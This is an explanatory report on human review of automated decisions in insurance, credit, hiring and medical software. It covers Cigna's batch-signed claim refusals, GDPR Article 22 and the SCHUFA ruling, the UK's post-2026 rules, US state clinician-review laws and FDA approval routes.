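# Human review of automated decisions in regulated industries: effects on deployment speed, trust and accountability

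## What human review of an automated decision is

In human review of an automated decision, a person examines a computer system's decision or recommendation about a case and can change it, before or after it takes effect. For example, an insurer's doctor checks a refusal that software has proposed, or a radiologist reads a mammogram on which a program has marked likely abnormalities. Such reviews are common in medicine, insurance, credit, hiring, transport and public benefits, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of treatment or a livelihood and the law often requires a person to take part.

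The reviewer is the person who carries out the examination. The affected person is the patient, applicant, claimant or worker whom the decision is about. Engineers and lawyers more often speak of a "human in the loop" or "human oversight", and they use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that "human-in-the-loop" covers both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The annotator plays no part in decisions about particular people.

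### One refused claim

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum traced what happened when the bill reached Cigna, the insurer that managed his company's health plan.

Cigna's claims software, PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), uses little data. It compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on a doctor's bill with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers the procedure medically necessary, and marks the claim for refusal if the codes do not match. For the purposes of review, it matters little that Cigna (2023) stresses that this is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, because the software still produced an output about a case and someone had to decide what to do with it. In the terms of the EU's AI Act, Cigna was both the provider, which builds or sells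 a system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions.

In many US states a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent the automated output to one of its medical directors. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed refusals in batches and never opened a patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors refused claims without examining them, and declined to give details. Approving outputs without examining the cases is called rubber-stamping. It differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, which can also affect a reviewer who does open the file.

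Van Terheyden then received a letter, signed by a medical director, which gave the reason that the test was not "medically necessary". Under the federal rule for employer health plans, published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a notice must give the specific reason for a refusal and the plan provision behind it. The plan can either set out the internal criterion it applied and the clinical judgment on the patient's own circumstances, or state that it will supply them free on request. A short letter can therefore be lawful even if the patient has to ask for the fuller explanation.

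The same rule gives the patient at least 180 days to appeal. The person who decides the appeal must not be the one who made the original refusal or that person's subordinate, must not defer to that refusal, and must consult a suitably trained health professional if it rested on medical judgment. A different Cigna doctor rejected van Terheyden's appeal in April 2022, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. Van Terheyden then went to an independent reviewer outside the company, who read the medical record and concluded in late June, seven months after the blood test, that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid for it.

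The independent reviewer's decision was an override, meaning a reviewer's change to the system's output. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases that reviewers change, and the agreement rate is the share of outputs they accept. Neither rate measures whether the outputs were correct. A director who signs fifty refusals at once has an agreement rate of 100 percent for that batch, even if ten of the refusals were wrong. The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, is more informative, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way to know is to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases.

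A lawyer in Europe would ask whether a person decided the first refusal. European and UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it is taken without meaningful human involvement, which roughly means involvement by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. A signature given in about a second, without the file, would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

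### Four arrangements

Van Terheyden's claim went through two kinds of review, one the software triggered and one he had to request. Deployers can choose from four basic arrangements and often combine them.

*Approval of every case* means that no output takes effect until a reviewer accepts it. Baum and Laux call this a gate, and contrast it with a switch, where the system runs by default and a person may step in. A gate looks much like a switch that gives the reviewer a short time to veto, but when the reviewer is away, cases wait at a gate and go through under a switch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but says reviewers come to rubber-stamp decisions as volume rises.

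*Review of flagged cases* sends the reviewer only those outputs that meet some trigger, such as a low confidence score or a refusal. The rest take effect without a person approving each one, so for those cases the deployer is running an autonomous system. PxDx works this way. According to Cigna, it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims in the program, and medical directors see those where the codes do not match. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, says this kind of escalation needs defined triggers, named people and response times. The trigger also determines which mistakes a reviewer can find. Cigna's doctors could stop a wrongful refusal but would never see a wrongful payment, which is a tolerable gap for patients. An employer whose staff look only at applicants shortlisted by software has the opposite gap, which harms the people wrongly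 rejected.

In *later checks on a sample*, a reviewer examines some of the decisions after they have taken effect, such as in a weekly audit. Baum and Laux observe that such a check corrects the system's future behaviour, through new settings or retraining, but doesn't change the decision already made. If the deployer holds back a day's decisions until the check is finished, however long that takes, the reviewer can still change them before they take effect. Many deployers hope to reach sampling through a step-down, a planned move from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample or only flagged cases. One energy-industry practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted people in the loop at the start in every case, and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human".

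The last arrangement is *review on request*, in which nobody looks at a case until the affected person objects. Tech Policy Press notes that EU law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a "right to obtain human intervention". Britain has recently moved further in this direction. According to the privacy-law blog Inside Privacy, the UK data protection regulator describes the amended rules as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Review on request costs little because few people ask for it. Cigna estimated in one internal document that 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. Some of the others could have their doctor resubmit the bill with a different code, and former employees said that many paid the bill themselves.

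The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises making human review more formal and robust as the risk to people's rights increases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise favours layered review, with case-by-case approval kept for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. To choose an arrangement, a deployer also has to know what the reviewer is meant to achieve.

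### What review is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who insist on a human rarely explain what that person should do. The paper lists nine possible roles. Some, such as protecting jobs or deliberately slowing a system down, are not meant to improve decisions. Others are about respect, since many people believe that a person facing a grave decision deserves to have another person make it. Four purposes come up often in regulated industries.

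The most familiar purpose of human review is catching errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud, charge people with it and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that found 93 percent of these accusations to be wrong. Of the accusations a person had reviewed, 44 percent were wrong. The difference is large, although the reviewed cases may have been of a different kind, and reviewers still let many false accusations through. Baum and Laux add that a reviewer is an independent check only to the extent that she could have reached her judgment without the system. A clinician who has spent years with an early-warning system in intensive care may come to judge danger in the system's terms, even when she overrides it.

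A reviewer may also be there to consider information the model lacks, because an output that is right for most people with the same data can be wrong for one of them. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. A model called nH Predict used details such as her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients among six million records, and estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although notes from the time recorded that she was in extreme pain and could not dress or reach the bathroom without help. A medical director at NaviHealth, the company behind the model, had cited the 16.6 days in finding that she no longer qualified for coverage. More than a year later, a federal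 judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care and called its decision "at best, speculative". NaviHealth maintains that the tool is a guide to planning care and is not used in coverage decisions.

Giving reasons is a separate task. An affected person needs them to decide whether to accept a decision or challenge it, and many models cannot supply reasons that would satisfy her. A reviewer can do so only if the reviewer understands why the system produced its output. Otherwise, Crootof and colleagues warn, the explanation is a rationalization after the fact. Some notices contain almost no explanation. *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, from KFF Health News, describes the notice that ended coverage for Judith Sullivan, a 76-year-old recovering from major surgery. It did not mention the wound that needed dressing every day or the stairs she could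 not climb. It stated that a medical director had reviewed her case but did not give the director's name or specialty.

Finally, review can provide someone to hold responsible. Crootof and colleagues accept that holding the reviewer responsible is fair when the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Formal power may not be enough. According to *LAAF*, no design can guarantee that an institution will be willing to accept the drawbacks of an override. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that workplaces penalize the person the law expects to overrule the machine.

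A form of review that serves one of these purposes can fail another. Cigna's batch signatures put a doctor's name on every refusal, so there was always somebody to answer for it. If the former employees are right, the signatures could not catch errors, because the doctors saw nothing that would have revealed them. The outside review that van Terheyden obtained caught the error, took account of his own record and gave a reason, but it did so for only one persistent patient, who was himself a physician. A sample audit might have revealed that Cigna was refusing a whole class of justified tests and let the company correct its list for everyone. But it would not have given van Terheyden an explanation, and he would not have got his $350 unless Cigna reopened old claims.

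Baum and Laux direct their strongest criticism at requiring a person to approve every case, the arrangement that looks safest. In their view, someone who must click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process, and clicking does not make them its overseer. Where the same employee must both approve cases and oversee the process, they recommend that someone else outside the daily flow of cases examine the overall pattern of decisions.

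### Three disputed claims

Advocates of human review claim that it does more than correct individual cases. One claim is that it speeds lasting deployment, because an organisation with reviewers gets a system into wide use sooner and keeps it there through audits, complaints and lawsuits. The initial launch would nearly always come sooner without reviewers. Wang (2026), in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, writes that organisations that know where to delegate and where to keep people in the loop "will move faster than those that do not". Wang is a chief executive, and the article draws on interviews for her forthcoming book on the subject. McClune holds that oversight should cost a little at the start and save a great deal later. A World Economic Forum article, *Businesses aren't prioritizing AI governance. Here's why that holds them back* (2026), makes a broader claim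 that governance in general, if built in early, steadies the work without slowing it.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) warns that continuous checking by experts raises cost and mental workload and scales badly. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PxDx list, told ProPublica that having doctors review each refusal by hand would be inefficient and would require hiring many more doctors. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 refusals. At five minutes a file, they would have spent 25,000 hours.

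Human review is also supposed to earn trust. Jesslyn Dymond, director of data ethics at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that keeping a human in the loop had been crucial to the company's efforts to build trust. She did not specify whose trust, and customers, professional staff and regulators may each want something different from a reviewer. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes the opposing view that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without telling them what the human does, so they get the appearance of oversight instead of the substance. Verfassungsblog (2025) makes the same argument about EU legislation.

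The remaining claim is that review secures accountability because a person who can be named and questioned made the decision. UnitedHealthcare, the largest US health insurer, relied on this claim when KFF Health News asked about coverage refusals like Sullivan's. A spokesperson said that "medical directors or other appropriate clinical personnel, not technology tools" make every final decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that, at least in government, requiring a human weakens accountability because it lets vendors and agencies shift blame for a faulty system to the employees who operate it.

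## When the law requires a human, and what counts as involvement

The oversight policies that Green criticises reach a deployer as legal texts, and the texts differ on when a person must take part and what that person must do. A deployer can work out its position by answering four questions in order:

1. Has the system made a decision about a person?
2. Does the decision have a legal or similarly serious effect on that person?
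3. Did the system take it without meaningful human involvement?
4. Does a law for the sector reserve the decision to a professional?

The general European and British rules on automated decisions apply only if there is a decision and it has a serious effect, though a sector rule may still apply in other cases.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a decision in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), as any conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what happens to a person or engage their rights. Under this definition, a checkout that accepts only certain payment cards makes no decision, because a person chose the cards beforehand and the machine applies that choice. A lettings platform does make a decision if it analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment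 behaviour and then bars them from expensive properties.

Refusing someone a benefit, a visa or a licence has a legal effect. The ICO treats automated hiring and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as similarly significant, but usually not a film recommendation. Some decisions are trivial for one person but serious for another. Unless a deployer is confident it can identify the people who would be seriously affected, the ICO wants it to apply the legal safeguards to everyone.

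Deployers most often go wrong on human involvement. The ICO studied more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and according to Inside Privacy, many of them described their recruitment software as only supporting human decisions. The ICO's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved and the software was in effect making the decisions. If these employers are typical, automated decisions are more common than official figures show. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 1 percent of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making, and acknowledges that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead.

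### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats this as a prohibition that a deployer can break even if nobody complains, although the wording suggests that someone has to object first.

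The prohibition has three exceptions. A deployer may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The exceptions are narrower for health data and other sensitive categories. Under all three, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A deployer can therefore either involve a person before the decision is made or rely on an exception and keep a person available afterwards. In October 2026, Article 22 still restricted solely automated decisions in the EU, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to a fine of 825 million euros against Uber.

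Nearly all discussion of the article now starts from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but cited trade secrecy and would not list the factors or their weights. It added that it only informed its business customers, who made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

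The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score could itself be a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court found the word "decision" broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It also found that the scoring was automated, since it is profiling, which means the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

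Whether the score had a significant effect depended on what lenders did with it. The German court in Wiesbaden asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. On those facts the score played "a determining role", and the CJEU ruled that producing it was itself a decision.

The judges also worried that treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in protection, because OQ could not then get an explanation from anyone. The agency would not owe her one, and the bank would generally not know how the agency had calculated the score.

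The judgment does not discuss a bank clerk's signature, but under its reasoning a signature is unlikely to count as human involvement. If the score is the decision, a human would have to be involved when the agency produces it. Nobody is, and the clerk signs later, at a different company. Her signature can still help the agency, but only as evidence that the bank does not draw strongly on the score, and if she agrees with the score in nearly every case, that suggests the bank does. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* gives a similar reading, in which people at the banks may have taken part but were following the scores for almost all credit decisions.

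Some practitioners read the ruling narrowly. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing argue that it covers only scores that lenders weigh heavily, so an agency falls outside Article 22 if lenders give significant weight to other factors. They call the court's premise questionable because, in their experience, agencies typically tell lenders by contract not to decide on the score alone. They also object to the Hamburg regulator's view that the ruling extends to AI-based decision systems more generally.

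The result depended on a finding of fact about how German banks behave, and another court could find otherwise about other lenders. But a contract clause is weak evidence of how lenders behave, because it records the agency's instructions to them, and the Wiesbaden court was concerned with what they did.

After the case, the agency also needed an exception. The only one before the court was authorisation by national law, and the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that German law provided it, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their production. Boardman and Lölfing think an agency could argue that scoring is necessary for the loan contract. They find consent less promising, because applicants will probably suffer if they refuse and so do not consent freely.

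### What the applicant can ask to know

Under a separate article of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, found her insufficiently creditworthy. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency owed her an explanation. The court enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

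According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

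An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not impose a blanket rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

These rulings give deployers an incentive to overstate human involvement. The GDPR guarantees an explanation for automated decisions, so a lender that persuades a regulator that a clerk makes the decision may also escape the duty to explain the logic of the score. If the clerk approves scores without examining them, the applicant gets neither an explanation nor a real review. Regulators therefore have another reason to scrutinize claims of human involvement.

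### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for public benefits. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) notes that the people overseeing a system should know its limits and the danger of automation bias, and should be able to ignore, change or halt an output where appropriate. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

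Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where as a rule two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the provider can satisfy the article with what Baum and Laux call a switch.

A lender that relies on a supervisor's power to stop automated refusals may still break Article 22 of the GDPR, because a supervisor who never looks at a refusal takes no part in it. Conversely, a loan officer who decides every application with care may satisfy the GDPR while using a high-risk system without the means to understand its limits, which the EU AI Act requires the provider to give her. Deployers therefore have to check their compliance with each law separately.

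The AI Act's duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not affect the GDPR, so a European lender cannot wait until 2027 to settle whether its clerk's review counts as human involvement.

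### Britain since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced its Article 22 on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. British law now permits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless a restriction applies, whereas EU law prohibits them unless an exception applies.

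Article 22A, one of the new articles in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) (the GDPR), defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

Article 22B restricts significant decisions taken by automation alone. A deployer may not use health data or another sensitive category of data in such a decision unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. The deployer also may not base such a decision on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for which an organisation does not have to weigh its interests against people's rights.

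For all other significant decisions that are solely automated, Article 22C requires the deployer to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the outcome. Most British deployers can therefore make the original decision without human involvement and offer human review on request.

Under Article 22D, a government minister can declare, by regulations that Parliament must approve, that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully. A minister could use this power to settle whether a clerk clicking to approve a decision counts as meaningful involvement.

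The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets parallel rules for police forces and other law-enforcement bodies. They may withhold the safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The law requires this human review because the affected person may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

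The statute does not spell out what "meaningful" involvement is, but the ICO's draft guidance tries to. A reviewer should assess the decision when doing so can still affect the outcome, and should have the ability to influence the decision and the discretion and authority to change it. She should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. She has to do this for every person she makes a decision about. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

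Other forms of human contact with the system do not count as involvement. Someone who designs the system acts before it makes a decision about anyone, and someone who only enters the data has no say in the result. If a bank sets credit limits automatically and a person looks at a case only when the customer objects, the original decision has no meaningful human involvement, because a reviewer must act before the bank applies the decision.

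In the draft, the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks as a substitute for human involvement because some decisions would then get no check. A deployer that moves from reviewing every case to reviewing one in twenty is therefore taking solely automated decisions in the other nineteen, provided they are significant. In Britain that is usually lawful, but the safeguards must be in place when sampling starts. In the EU, the deployer would first need an exception.

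The ICO's list does not mention time. A reviewer with authority, training and the full file, but only a few seconds for each case, could appear to meet most of it. She would presumably fail to take the relevant data into account, but a regulator would have to infer this from her speed.

All this remains provisional. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the final guidance had not appeared by mid-November. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement from DCMS, the responsible ministry.

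A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also being developed. It will carry more weight than guidance because the ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law. To inform the code, the ICO asked companies in October for evidence about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and buying on someone's behalf (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

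The delay probably slows AI adoption. The ICO's impact assessment cites a survey in which 34 percent of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as one of the top barriers to adopting AI. The survey asked about compliance in general, so it does not measure how much of the hesitation comes from doubt about human review. But a firm that does not know whether its reviewers count as human involvement also does not know which safeguards it must build, and it may well postpone deployment until it does.

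Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants clearer and stronger legal rules on automated decisions, and says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It set out this position in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the announcement accompanying its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee took evidence from regulators, technology firms and campaigners before publishing the report on 14 September.

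According to Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at DCMS but was writing in a personal capacity, the committee's report also calls for a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not simply shaped. This standard is stricter than the ICO's. A trained loan officer with full authority can meet the ICO's criteria and still judge every applicant in light of the score, which is the first thing on her screen. Crick would also require that reviewers have the permission and practical power to act on an independent judgment in the time available.

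The government had two months to answer these recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Until the law changes, British deployers work from its current wording, "no meaningful human involvement", and a regulator's draft interpretation of that phrase.

### Denials that only a clinician may make

The European and British rules apply across sectors. American states have also passed laws on particular kinds of decision, with the clearest examples in health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to judge whether care is medically necessary. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent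 in the clinical issues, may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

The Act's wording would make it hard for an insurer to defend itself as Cigna did, by stressing that its claims software is not AI, because "other software tool" covers a simple comparison of codes. The Act also specifies what the clinician must review, so a medical director who signs refusals in batches without opening a file does not meet its requirements, even with the right licence. It sets no minimum time for each case.

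Other states word the requirement differently. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Also in 2025, Texas barred companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly".

In Arizona, a doctor can apparently start from the software's recommendation as long as she does not rely on it alone. In Texas, however, if an insurer's software recommends a refusal, that recommendation may count as part of the determination even if the doctor who signs has read everything.

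All three laws restrict refusals but not approvals. An insurer can therefore pay most claims automatically and send only the proposed refusals to clinicians. This keeps approvals fast, but the insurer must employ enough clinicians to review the refusals. State insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover a large share of working Americans. Patients in these plans depend mainly on the federal appeal rules that van Terheyden used.

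### A lender's clerk and her click

Suppose a lender's policy is to refuse everyone whose credit score falls below a cut-off. Its software obtains the score and drafts the refusal. A clerk sees the applicant's name, the score and a "confirm" button. In one month, 2,000 applicants fall below the cut-off. The clerk lets 10 of them through and refuses the other 1,990, or 99.5 percent.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act concerns medical care, so it does not protect these applicants. The state also has privacy rules on automated decisions, but neither the SCHUFA judgment nor the ICO's list settles whether the clerk's click would count as human involvement under those rules. The lender should check their current text before relying on the clerk.

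In the EU, much depends on where the score comes from. If the lender buys it from an agency, the facts are close to those of SCHUFA, and 99.5 percent is "almost all" on any reading. The agency has then taken an automated decision, so it needs an exception and owes the applicant an explanation. The lender may have obligations too, because the CJEU left open the possibility that the bank's own refusal also falls under Article 22.

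If the lender calculates the score itself, the gap that worried the CJEU disappears, because one company holds the information and makes the decision. The remaining question is whether the clerk took part in that decision. She saw only a name and a score, so she had no basis for a different answer. The refusals are therefore solely automated, and the lender must argue that they are necessary for entering into a loan contract or find another exception. It must also offer human intervention to applicants who ask, and it could hardly defend sending them back to the same clerk with the same information.

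The lender could try to fix the arrangement by giving the clerk payslips, bank statements, twenty minutes a file and the authority to lend below the cut-off. If she then approved 200 of the 2,000, the lender could fairly argue that the score no longer determines the outcome, though the CJEU has not said how far below "almost all" the refusals must fall.

Suppose instead that she reads every file carefully and still refuses 1,980, because the score is accurate and most of these applicants could not have repaid. Her agreement rate is 99 percent, nearly the same as when she only clicked. A test based on how often lenders follow the score would not distinguish careful review from clicking. The lender would have to show what she examined and that she was free to disagree. Even if she was careful, the law might still apply to an outside agency that supplied the score, because of the refusal rate.

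In Britain, the lender probably could not argue successfully that there is no automated decision because a manager chose the cut-off and the software only applies it, as a checkout applies a list of payment cards. The software applies the cut-off to a score that is itself an evaluation of the applicant, as with the lettings platform. A refusal of credit is significant, and the click does not meet the ICO's criteria.

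However, the consequences are milder than in the EU. If the lender uses no sensitive data and does not rely on a recognised legitimate interest, it may refuse applicants automatically. It must inform them, listen to their case, give them access to a person and let them contest the result. These duties apply whether or not a clerk clicks to confirm each refusal, so the click adds wages and delay without changing the lender's legal position. The lender would do better to have the clerk handle challenges instead of the 2,000 refusals, with the files in front of her and the authority to lend.

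## How having a human reviewer changes the route to approval

The British lender gained no legal benefit from its clerk's click, but providers of medical software and driverless cars may benefit from keeping a human reviewer. A regulator often has to approve their systems before anyone uses them, and it may ask for less evidence, or none, if a person checks the output. Keeping a reviewer can therefore get a product to market sooner, but it is harder to tell whether it also lets the provider run the system without a reviewer sooner.

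### Software a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a category that includes much of the software used to diagnose and treat patients. In 2016 Congress removed some of this software from the category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
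2. It works with medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her, without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, and its provider can sell it without FDA review. If the same software made its recommendations to patients or their carers rather than to a professional, it would be a device.

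To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the provider explain in plain language how the algorithm works, which data its developers used and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. Unlike the lender's clerk, a clinician then has something to check the recommendation against. But the provider does not have to show that clinicians check it. The statute concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so the software does not become a device just because a doctor accepts every recommendation without checking it.

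The FDA considers how much time is available for review, which is not among the ICO's criteria in Britain. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency will oversee it as a device.

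The exemption requires a clinician to review the program's output, but a program that analyses medical images doesn't qualify however much time the clinician has. Without FDA review, a program may use a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a suggested diagnosis, which she then revises and finalises. If the program also analyses the image to produce those findings, it needs FDA review, even though the same radiologist checks the draft.

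The FDA has recently become more lenient. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, compares the 2022 guidance with a version published on 6 January and replaced three weeks later. In 2022 the FDA expected exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. It now accepts a single recommendation in some cases and no longer treats risk scores as a bar to exemption. Software that gives one specific answer still legally fails the third condition, but the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA can change this policy, so a provider that relies on it has no lasting right to the exemption.

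Cooley objects to the FDA's treatment of automation bias, arguing that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice and that the agency cites only one article in support, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The evidence is thin, but doctors' ability to decide quickly does not show that they can quickly examine a program's reasoning, which is what the fourth condition is about.

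### The 510(k) and De Novo routes

Most software that falls outside the exemption goes through 510(k), in which the provider shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no such predecessor. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list through 2025, or 96 percent, went through 510(k).

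Neither the 510(k) nor the De Novo route formally depends on human review, but a product with a reviewer is more likely to have a predecessor to cite in a 510(k). Many programs that help radiologists are already on the market, and a new one can cite them. The first system to make a diagnosis without a doctor had no predecessor, so it had to take the harder De Novo route. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later products can cite that device in a 510(k), so the first company to remove the reviewer bears most of the burden of De Novo review.

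Several counts give the time from submission to decision. The consultancy BCG, working with UCLA Biodesign, compared AI devices with similar standard products. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, covers a single year in its *2025 Year in Review*. The 2024 figures below cover all 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in its moderate-risk class that year.

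| Devices and route | Period | Number | Median days to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard devices, 510(k) | 2010–2024 | 6,404 | 106 |
| AI devices, 510(k) | 2010–2024 | 691 | 133 |
| Machine-learning devices, 510(k) | 2024 | 159 | 151 |
| Machine-learning devices, De Novo | 2024 | 9 | 372 |
| AI devices, 510(k) | 2025 | 295 | 142 |

In 2024 the De Novo route took about seven months longer than a 510(k), though nine devices are too few for a precise estimate. Review time also varies widely by type of 510(k). Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* reports medians of 29 and 170.5 days for different submission routes among that quarter's 86 authorisations, and notes that a De Novo can take more than a year. The 29-day median is probably for changes that companies made to their own cleared products.

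These figures compare approval routes, and some De Novo devices have nothing to do with replacing a human reviewer, so the figures don't measure how much time autonomy adds. They also start when the FDA receives a submission, so they leave out the time a company spends gathering evidence.

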